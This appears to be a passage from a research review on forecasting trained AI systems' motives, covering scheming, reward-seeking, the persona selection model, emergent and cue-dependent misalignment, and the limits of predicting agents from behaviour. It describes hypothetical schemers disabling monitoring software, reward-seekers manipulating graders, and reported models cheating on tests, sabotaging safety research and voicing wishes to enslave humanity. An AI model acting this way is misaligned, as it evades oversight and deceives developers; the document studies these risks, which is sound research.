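A reward-seeker aims at reward itself. A schemer has some other long-term aim and values influence as a means to it. It performs well in training because a system that does badly may never get the chance to act on its aims. Influence helps with almost any long-term aim, so selection does little to constrain which aim a schemer has. A kludge is a bundle of habits, each tied to the contexts in which it earned reward, such as hard-coding the answers to tests or flattering users. All three can produce the same behaviour if it alone earns the most reward, but they might behave differently even in training if several behaviours tie for the most reward.

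Suppose that after release, the system finds a way to switch off the software that monitors it. A schemer would switch it off if it expected to get away with it, and might also try to influence how developers train later models. A reward-seeker would switch it off only if that raised its score. This doesn't necessarily make a reward-seeker safer, because a capable one could find unusual ways to raise its score, including manipulating the people who assign it. A kludge would keep flattering users and hard-coding answers in familiar settings, but it would be unlikely to carry out a competent plan of a kind that training never rewarded.

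### Why selection needs a prior

As in the mixture model, reward can't determine which of several motives training favours if they all earn the same amount. Suppose a fourth motive, doing the task honestly, earns 0.8 on average because it never leads the model to exploit flawed tests, while the other three earn 0.9. The table uses the natural-gradient rule.

| Motive | Average reward | Weight at the start | Weight at t = 50 |
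|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Kludge | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Reward-seeking | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Scheming | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Training has nearly eliminated honest work, but the other three are still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. Amplification would have increased the kludge's lead under the ordinary gradient. Either way, the forecast depends on starting weights that nobody has measured, so the forecaster has to supply a prior.

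There are conflicting arguments about this prior. Scheming covers a huge number of possible aims, so it might be likely overall even if each aim is unlikely. But a schemer has to work out that doing well on each task serves its aim, which takes computation that a habit doesn't need. A kludge needs separate habits for different kinds of task, so more varied training should favour a single general motive. Training may also not favour any one motive over the rest. In human evolution, for example, curiosity, status-seeking and a taste for risk all helped some of our ancestors to reproduce, and they now lead people into very different lives.

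### Reflection and deliberation

Processes other than selection can shape a motive. A system might think about its aims, notice that they conflict and revise them, without being rewarded for it. The behavioural selection model leaves this out. In a later clarification, one of its authors calls this the most important omission and accepts that reflection and deliberation might be the main cause of AI motives. Similarly, human motives owe a great deal to culture as well as to natural selection.

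The author replies that the model is still quite predictive in the short to medium term. When the clarification appeared, AI systems still tended to lose coherence over very long contexts, with errors accumulating faster than the systems corrected them. This limited how far they could develop a culture of their own. The author expects motives to change more after release as systems gain better memory, communicate more with copies of themselves and continue to learn. The author concedes a good deal here, because the capable, long-running systems most likely to scheme successfully are also those for which a forecast made at the end of training would be least reliable.

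### Characters learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, propose a rival idealisation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They start from the fact that pretraining teaches a network to predict text by and about people. To continue a story about two former colleagues who want the same job, for instance, a network has to represent what each of them wants. Marks et al. call the characters that a network can simulate "personas". Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with the Assistant, so its traits should predict what the system will do.

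Marks and colleagues forecast the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. The reasoning resembles the Bayesian update on urns. Suppose that 1 per cent of possible assistants are malicious, and that malicious assistants leave a security hole in half of their programs, while well-meaning ones do so by mistake in 1 per cent. One insecure program then raises the probability of malice from 1 per cent to 34 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed at 1 per cent. In inoculation prompting, developers therefore add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the behaviour is no longer evidence of a bad character.

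Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse personas because they already offer a flexible way to produce goal-directed behaviour, and because networks probably tend to adapt existing mechanisms. Most post-training also rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show. This argument supplies the kind of prior that the behavioural selection model lacks, but the argument may weaken as post-training grows. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona.

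The persona model can be hard to refute. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first said this was incorrect, then said it was correct. Few people would do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying and failing to portray a coherent character. They may be right, but if a failed portrayal can explain any behaviour that no person would show, such behaviour can hardly count against the persona model.

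### Where the predictions differ

The two models are compatible in principle, since personas could serve as the prior over cognitive patterns. But they make different predictions when reward favours one narrow behaviour that people associate with a bad character, such as cheating on coding tests. If the prior favours habits, the behavioural selection model predicts that the system will cheat on similar tests but otherwise change little. If the prior favours reward-seeking, the system should cheat wherever it can fool a grader. The persona model predicts that the system may also become malicious in conversations unrelated to tests or scores. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Asking Claude to cheat during training prevented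 the desire for world domination.

The models also differ on how unfamiliar an AI's motives could be. A schemer in the behavioural selection model can have almost any long-term aim, while Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Marks and colleagues are less sure what to expect when training involves work unlike anything a human character does, such as running hundreds of factories directly. The persona model therefore gives little guidance in such cases, but selection would still favour whatever earned reward.

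A system might even deceive people without portraying a deceptive character. Marks and colleagues imagine developers training a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could portray a well-informed person who lies, or it could switch, for these questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. Both solutions satisfy the developers. In the second, someone who examined each character would find no dishonesty, because the deception lies in the switch. The behavioural selection model covers this case easily, since a rule for switching characters is a cognitive pattern that training can strengthen.

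### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The best-known evidence on how motives generalise comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. Nature Asia's summary reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on narrow bad behaviour leads to much broader bad behaviour.

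*Emergent misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, first reported the effect and covered ten training runs on insecure code and six on each of three comparison datasets. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, nor did "jailbroken" models, which had learned to comply with harmful requests. The third comparison dataset had the same insecure code in its responses, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, and models trained on it also appeared normal. This comparison is the most informative of the three, because a habit of writing insecure code fits both insecure-code datasets equally well and so can't explain why only one produced hostility. The persona model can explain the difference, because insecure code suggests malice only when the user didn't ask for it.

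However, the persona model explained this result only after it was known. Betley and colleagues wrote in their announcement that they did not fully understand the phenomenon, and Marks and colleagues published their account only in February 2026. That account doesn't explain why the figure was 20 per cent. Most of the trained model's answers were still acceptable, so "has become malicious" is at best a partial description. In the *Nature* paper, Betley and colleagues call for a science that can predict when and why training will have such effects.

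### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Several interventions appear to prevent emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these interventions remove the misalignment or only hide it. In one experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the model eight questions unrelated to coding. They asked the questions either plainly or after a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) telling the model to format its answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

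| Model | Insecure share of training data | No system prompt | Coding system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

When 20 per cent of the training data was insecure code, the coding prompt multiplied GPT-4o's odds of giving a misaligned answer by at least 70. When all of the data was insecure code, a coding context raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20 to 65 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 7. The comparison is rough because the prompts may have differed, but diluting the insecure code seems to have made the misalignment much more dependent on context.

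A topic can also serve as the cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes containing poison. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Neither idealisation in its simplest form predicts this pattern. A habit tied to code or fish should not produce harmful advice on other subjects, and a single Assistant with worse traits should misbehave even without the cue. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", or different characters for different contexts. Training would then have selected a kludge of whole characters instead of narrow habits.

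The persona model can accommodate conditional personas if the prompt is evidence about which character is speaking, but two results don't fit it easily. The first involves the teaching dataset, which had seemed harmless. GPT-4.1 models trained on it almost never gave misaligned answers to the ordinary test prompts, but did so 7.1 per cent of the time when the prompts also mentioned preparing materials for a class. This shouldn't happen if requested code is no evidence of malice. In GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3 per cent.

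The other awkward result comes from a dataset with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, and 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave their name as Hitler in 31 per cent of responses when a question used the format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, seven of the ten used the name in at most 1 per cent of responses. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the name back at substantial rates, although it ought to make a Hitler persona less likely. The models were probably responding to the instruction's wording more than to what it implied about their character. Results varied widely between models, and another inoculation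 prompt worked much better, so this experiment is a weak basis for a general rule.

Hidden misalignment can also be rare. GPT-4o, trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, had a misalignment rate of 0.41 per cent under the coding prompt. This was about ten times the rate without the prompt, but far below the rates in the table.

The original experiments had already shown that a coding context made misalignment more common, so Dubiński and colleagues were extending a known pattern. They also tested a new prediction, that inoculation should leave less hidden misalignment when a model trains on its own responses. The prompt already explains wrong answers that the model gave on request, so training on them should be less likely to teach it another reason for giving them. They used deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, and tested the trained models with the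 inoculation prompt in place. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6 per cent after training on another model's. In a second version of the experiment, training on the model's own responses also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. The predicted reduction therefore appeared in two of the three models, but misalignment was not eliminated.

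### Rewarding good behaviour

If bad behaviour can spread from one area to others, good behaviour might too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested this by replacing 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The conversations covered twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them.

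The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Jagadeesh and colleagues count 30 improvements and three declines as statistically significant. They then trained another model, adding only conversations about health, and it did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0 per cent. Its score on a test of general misalignment based on work by Betley and colleagues rose less, from 84.0 to 87.7, which could easily be chance.

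The gains depended on rewarding the beneficial traits. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the original multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. Extra caution explains only part of the gain. The new model refused more often on the alignment tests (23.9 per cent, up from 13.2), but when both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

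These results are evidence against a kludge of narrow habits, since a habit of honesty about medicine should not reduce cheating in code. They are weaker evidence against reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker might have learned that graders reward honesty and so behave well whenever it suspects a test. The drop in cheating makes this less likely, since cheating to pass the impossible tasks would be an obvious way for a reward-seeker to score well. The multi-domain model also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, which should look less like tests. But the average gain on these was only 3.6 points, so some of the overall improvement may depend on prompts that look like tests.

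The persona model also predicts that good behaviour will spread, and Jagadeesh and colleagues cite this prediction as part of their motivation. This is closer to an advance prediction than anything in the work on insecure code. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the transfer from health to other areas was "initially surprising to us" and partly inspired the study, so the published experiment confirmed an effect they had already seen. They also found that scores on different alignment tests were only weakly related across OpenAI's models, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. If one stable character largely determined all these behaviours, the correlation would probably be higher.

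The training also made the model harder to corrupt. A prompt asking for bad medical advice lowered the comparison model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the new model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. The new model also held up better after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. But the comparison model in that experiment had received no reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

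### Reading about well-behaved AI

Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, arguing that models should learn from role models much as children do. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that more descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour in pretraining made the finished assistant behave better or worse, respectively. A month later, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a larger test of the same idea.

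The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well and another on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing badly. The third skipped this stage, called midtraining. All three then had the same reasoning training in areas such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found. The version trained on examples of good AI and the one trained on examples of bad AI scored about the same on five of seven conversational tests, and each did better on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the version that had skipped midtraining. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, such as by writing code or handling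 files, the average scores did not differ significantly.

This is the clearest case in which the persona model's forecast came before the published result, and the forecast failed on the more realistic tests. The failure may not be general, since OpenAI used only one collection of documents and suggests that using more text or starting earlier might work better. OpenAI also suggests that both sets of documents made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which would explain why even bad examples sometimes helped.

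The behavioural selection model doesn't explain the result either. Rewards for mathematics and coding don't obviously favour a well-meaning character over a malicious one, so selection alone gives no reason to expect the difference between them to fade. Yet scores on most of the conversational tests rose during this training, whichever documents the model had read.

The two OpenAI studies suggest that rewarding a model's own good conduct affects its later behaviour more than training it on documents about other AI systems behaving well. Under the persona model, both are evidence about the Assistant, but the model doesn't determine how much weight each should carry. The studies also differed in timing. The documents came before reinforcement learning, while the rewarded conversations were part of it, so the documents' effect may have had more time to fade.

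## What behaviour in training leaves undetermined

A forecast of a system's motives needs a prior because several motives can produce the same behaviour in training. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can predict without a prior. They assume that the observer has unlimited data on an agent's decisions and their results, and that the agent always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own world model. Even under these generous assumptions, the observer often can't tell what the agent will do once conditions change.

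### Beliefs as a causal model

A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables and from hidden random factors. An intervention in such a model replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. For example, if a drug holds every patient's blood pressure at a set level, diet and fitness no longer affect blood pressure, but blood pressure still affects health as before.

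Bellot and colleagues write the agent's world model in this form. They claim only that the agent behaves as if it stored such rules. An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for all the observed variables, whichever decision the agent makes. The rules in a grounded agent's model may still differ from the real ones, as long as they produce the same probabilities in training.

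An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision because, under every world model that fits the data, some alternative is better. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two possible decisions, weak and strong predictability are the same. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

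### Two world models for one medical AI

In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, also affects health. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. In the table, 1 means healthy after treatment and 0 means not healthy. The table gives the results in training, then the predictions of two world models, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at 1.

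| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Training, treatment 0 | Training, treatment 1 | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

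Both models reproduce the training results exactly. An AI with either model would choose treatment 1 for the average patient in training, because it works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent. Once the drug fixes blood pressure at 1, an AI with model A would keep choosing treatment 1, but an AI with model B would switch to treatment 0. More training data of the same kind would not show which model the AI has.

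The models agree about types 1 and 4 because these patients' blood pressure was already 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. They disagree about types 2, 3 and 5 because nobody has seen how these patients respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is 1.

Without knowing the patient types, an observer can work out how large the disagreement could be. In training, 40 per cent of patients had a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 1 worked for all of them. It might work for all or none of the other 60 per cent, so its success rate after the intervention lies between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 worked for half of the patients with a blood pressure of 1, so its success rate lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

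The preference gap is the amount by which the AI expects one treatment to do better than the other. Its lowest possible values are

- treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4
- treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

The observer can rule out a treatment only if the gap in favour of the other is above zero in every model that fits the data. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Model B reaches the bound of −0.4. To reach −0.8, the AI would need a third model, in which treatment 1 works for types 2, 3 and 5 when their blood pressure is 1 and treatment 0 works for none of them.

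These bounds describe the extremes, and Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh one model against another. Suppose an observer treats each of the six unseen outcomes (three patient types, two treatments) as a coin flip. Treatment 1 is better in 42 of the 64 possible models, treatment 0 is better in 7, and the two are equally good in 15. This observer could reasonably bet on treatment 1, but only because of the coin-flip prior.

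### When an observer can rule something out

The first theorem of Bellot and colleagues covers interventions that fix a variable at a known value. When the AI decides without information about the individual patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 if and only if

a > b + (1 − q).

Here q is the share of training cases in which blood pressure already had its new value, a is the share of all training cases in which blood pressure had that value and treatment 1 worked, and b is the corresponding share for treatment 0. The treatments are assumed not to affect blood pressure. If the inequality fails, some world model that fits the data makes treatment 0 at least as good as treatment 1.

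Since a can't exceed q, q must be more than one half for the observer to predict the AI. In the medical example q is 0.4, so the AI would have been unpredictable whatever the outcomes in training. Suppose instead that q is 0.8, and that among patients with a blood pressure of 1, treatment 1 works for 90 per cent and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. Then a is 0.72 and the right-hand side is 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36, so the observer can rule out treatment 0.

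Decisions about a particular group, such as patients with a certain symptom, are harder to predict. If 10 per cent of patients have the symptom and the other rates stay the same, the general form of the theorem allows treatment 1's success rate in the group to be as low as 26 per cent and treatment 0's to be as high as 77 per cent. The range is wide because the drug changes the blood pressure of 20 per cent of all patients, and the observer cannot rule out that it also gives them the symptom.

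Training in several environments tightens the bounds. Suppose the new environment fixes both blood pressure and heart rate at 1, and both had this value in 30 per cent of the original training cases. That leaves 70 per cent of cases unknown. If the AI has also trained on patients whose blood pressure was fixed at 1 by a drug, and 80 per cent of them had a heart rate of 1, the unknown share falls to 20 per cent. For each decision, the observer can use whichever environment gives the tightest bound.

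If the observer knows only that something will change how blood pressure is determined, training behaviour rules out nothing. Bellot and colleagues prove that the preference gap between any two decisions could then be as low as −1, the worst possible value. For example, the change might reverse every patient's blood pressure. Types 1 and 4 would then have a value of 0 and the others 1, and the training data would contain no patient in the same condition.

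Some knowledge of the new environment makes the AI more predictable. If the AI moves to an older population and knows that 90 per cent of patients there have a blood pressure of 1, the lower bounds for that 90 per cent are about −0.56 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −1 for the reverse. These bounds are not the tightest possible, so the AI may be more predictable than they imply.

An observer can learn even less from behaviour about whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair. On one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if the result would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, such as the other sex. Bellot and colleagues studied the difference in utility that the AI expects such a change to make. They prove that the values consistent with its behaviour always include zero and span a range of 1, on a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1. An observer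 can therefore never conclude from behaviour that the AI thinks it is being unfair, or that it thinks it is close to being fair.

### Less generous assumptions

Real agents are not perfectly grounded, so Bellot and colleagues let the AI's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation. This means the AI can misjudge the probability of any event by at most 0.1. They estimated the new bounds by sampling probabilities at random, and got −0.55 and −0.88. The exact values are slightly lower, −0.6 and −0.9. Each bound depends on two probabilities, and the worst case reduces each by 0.1 where possible.

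An agent may also maximise imperfectly. If it notices a difference between decisions only when the expected gain exceeds some threshold, the observer can rule out a decision only when the gap is certain to exceed that threshold. In the example where treatment 1 leads by 0.72 to 0.36, the prediction holds for any threshold below 0.36.

A mistake about what the AI wants does more damage. Suppose the AI pursues its own measure of health, which counts at least 90 per cent of healthy patients as healthy. The table compares the resulting bounds with the others.

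| What the observer knows | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug fixes blood pressure at 1, AI fully grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Same, but AI's probabilities off by up to 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Same as the first row, but AI pursues its own measure of health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90 per cent of patients now have a blood pressure of 1 | −0.56 | −1 |
| Blood pressure changes in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

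For the AI with its own measure of health, each bound is 0.9 times a probability, minus 1, so it can never be above zero. An observer who assumes nothing more therefore could not rule out a treatment, however lopsided the training results were. The AI's measure might also count sick patients as healthy, and the observer would need to assume a limit on how often it does.

Knowledge of causes can narrow the range. If the AI's model contains no hidden factor that affects both blood pressure and health, patients whose blood pressure was already 1 are a fair guide to everyone else. The AI should then expect treatment 1 to work for all patients and treatment 0 for half, so it would choose treatment 1. Models A and B violate this assumption. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds still tighten under a weaker version, in which the assumption holds only among patients who share some other observed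 feature.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In the medical example, the observer knows what the AI wants and has to guess its beliefs. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually knows how actions lead to outcomes and tries to infer from an agent's behaviour which reward it is pursuing, which may differ from the reward used in training. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which rewards fit the same behaviour, for several kinds of agent.

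Some of these rewards differ only in when they pay. Suppose that an agent can take 1 now or wait a step for 1.2, and that it multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. Waiting is worth 1.08, so it waits. Another agent pays 9 to start waiting and receives 11.2 at the end, which is worth −9 + 0.9 × 11.2, again 1.08. The two agents behave identically. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89, waiting is worth 1.07 to the first agent and 0.97 to the second, so only the first still waits. The general rule, known as potential shaping, is

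R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. Φ can be any function of the state that is zero at the end of an episode. What the agent gains on entering a state, it gives back on leaving.

Other rewards differ in the value they give each outcome. Suppose that an action leads to the left or right room equally often. A reward of 1 for either room and a reward of 2 for the left room alone both average 1, so both make the action better than a guaranteed reward of 0.8. If the action starts leading to the right room 70 per cent of the time, the second reward averages 0.6, and an agent pursuing it should take the guaranteed 0.8 instead.

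Neither ambiguity matters while the environment stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if the agent follows Boltzmann choice, an observer with enough data can recover a reward that ranks all policies correctly in that environment. If the agent is perfectly optimal, the observer learns which policies are best but usually not how the others compare.

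The guarantee disappears when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however small, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include some that are as far apart as their distance measure allows. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, if the agent's actions make some difference. Skalse and colleagues had already shown that the inferred reward could take any average value wherever the effects of actions change. This requires that the reward can vary with the outcome of an action, as in the two-room example.

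An observer can also be wrong about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Someone who assumes Boltzmann choice can misjudge how random the agent is and still rank all policies correctly, but any other mistake about how the agent chooses can make the ranking wrong. Finding only the best policy requires less: the agent must take every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the observer instead assumes the agent is perfectly optimal, any error in that assumption can lead to the wrong policy.

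These results concern what can be guaranteed, and a sensible observer would be unlikely to guess that an agent pays 9 to receive 11.2. A preference for simple rewards may well give good forecasts, but it is an additional prior. It can also fail when the observer has to learn both the reward and how the agent pursues it. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that, in this case, a preference for overall simplicity always allows some degenerate solutions. Data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity about rewards, much as it does for beliefs.

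### Do trained agents have world models?

The predictability theorems assume that the agent has a world model and that it is grounded. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) partly justify these assumptions in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that if an agent can pursue many different goals, each made up of a series of steps, anyone who knows how the agent acts can work out how its environment behaves.

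The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals. In 100 attempts at some action, it must get a certain result either at most r times or more than r times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. If it switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 30, the result must occur about 30 per cent of the time. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a model of the environment. If P is a true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

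|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where n is the number of successive steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. The agent's chance of reaching a goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

For an event with probability 0.3 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that is half as successful as it could be. Even a mediocre agent must therefore contain a good deal of information about its environment if it can handle long goals. But for a rare event with probability 0.001, the error can be more than four times the probability, so the agent may contain almost no information about it.

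Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee, but the procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. It is not yet known whether this works in environments with far more states, or where the agent sees only part of the environment, a case the theorem does not cover.

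The theorem supports grounding better than it supports prediction. The model it recovers describes what each action leads to in the training environment (the training columns of the table in the medical example), but not what the agent expects after an intervention. Richens and colleagues note that their model generally can't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. They contrast this with earlier work by Richens and Everitt, who proved that an agent able to adapt to enough distribution shifts must have learned a causal model. To use that result, developers would first have to know that the agent adapts well, which is a large part of what they wanted to predict.

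An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour of this kind reveals nothing about the environment's probabilities. The medical AI makes one decision and succeeds or fails at once, so its grounding is an assumption that the theorem does not support.

Recent evidence on language models is mixed. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests them on forecasting, inferring beliefs and predicting the effects of interventions in simulated worlds with many agents. GLM-5.3 was best at forecasting quantities but did worse than chance at inferring traits. Most models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but nearly all predicted its size less accurately than a forecast of no effect would have. If a model's decisions use the same knowledge as its answers, these results fit poorly with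 the assumption of grounding, although an agent may act on knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers.

### Evidence from inside the network and from its history

Examining a network's internal activity gives researchers evidence beyond its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues cite a network trained on descriptions of moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict legal moves in new positions. But a network can represent the board without modelling what each action would cause. Richens and colleagues add that researchers often find such representations by training a separate tool, called a probe, to read them, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or the probe. The probe may also need retraining after a distribution shift, which is when a forecaster would want to rely on it.

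For the medical AI, researchers could look for the internal representation of blood pressure, set it to 1 for patients whose real value is 0, and see which treatment the AI chooses. The edit would have to represent blood pressure as fixed by a drug. If the network processed it as a natural value, the AI would respond as it does to patients of type 1 or 4 and choose treatment 1, whether it had model A or model B. Asking the AI what it would do is simpler, but Bellot and colleagues point out that its answer may not match its later behaviour.

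Training history can help in two ways. It may show that the agent has already learned from an environment like the new one. The tighter bounds for several environments then apply, if the agent still remembers what it learned there. Training history may also make some of the remaining possibilities more likely than others. For example, latent policy gradients forecast a maze agent's preferences from its past goals. To do the same for the medical AI, researchers would need similar AIs with known training histories, each already tested on patients whose blood pressure a drug had fixed.

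## Why a regularity found in training fails elsewhere

The limits on predicting the medical AI hold even for an observer with unlimited training data. Patterns in the behaviour of trained networks also break for more specific reasons, and developers can check for some of these before release. An equation from Zhao's monograph helps to locate the problem:

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f).

Here f is the trained system, P is the training distribution and Q is the distribution of inputs after release. R is the average error on each distribution, and Δ is the extra error that comes from the shift. A system that errs on 2 per cent of training inputs and 30 per cent of inputs after release has a Δ of 28 percentage points. The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything without a limit on Δ. The usual check is to test the system on fresh data from the training distribution, which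 estimates only R_P.

### Inputs that training never contained

If a shift only makes some familiar inputs more common, Δ has a limit. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) starts from a standard bound. If no group of inputs is more than ν times as common after release as in training, and the correct answers stay the same, the error after release is at most ν times the training error. With a training error of 1 per cent and a ν of 5, it can't exceed 5 per cent. But if some inputs that appear after release were never in training, ν is infinite and the bound is useless.

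Zhao proves that no other bound can fill this gap without further assumptions. Suppose that 10 per cent of inputs after release belong to a set A that never occurs in training, and that two yes-or-no tasks have the same correct answers outside A and opposite ones inside it. Both tasks produce the same training data, so training produces the same system for both. Any answer the system gives inside A is right for one task and wrong for the other. It must therefore be wrong on at least half of the inputs in A for at least one of the tasks, which adds at least 5 percentage points to its error after release, even if it made no errors in training.

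Networks can do much worse than random guessing on combinations missing from their training data. Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021), in *Pointer Value Retrieval*, trained two image networks on squares of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer: 0 to 3 means the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. They kept certain digits out of certain positions during training, so that, for example, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3. They then tested the networks only on the missing combinations. Both networks reached 100 per cent accuracy in training but did worse than random guessing on the test. When training included every combination, both also reached 100 per cent on new images.

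In training, the answer was never 1, 2 or 3 when the pointer was 0, so the networks learned to give those answers very low scores in that case. In the test, one of those answers was always correct when the pointer was 0. A network that had learned to follow the pointer would have had the same training accuracy, so training accuracy could not have distinguished the two.

A bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao also sets out, shows where such a failure comes from. For two-way classification,

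new error ≤ training error + discrepancy + λ.

The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all pairs of candidate rules, between how often the two rules disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. λ is the lowest combined error of any single rule on training and new inputs. The pointer task has ten possible answers, but the same reasoning applies. Training error is zero, and λ is zero because following the pointer always works. But the discrepancy is as large as it can be, because "follow the pointer" and "follow the pointer, but never give an answer that training ruled out" agree on every training image and disagree on every test image.

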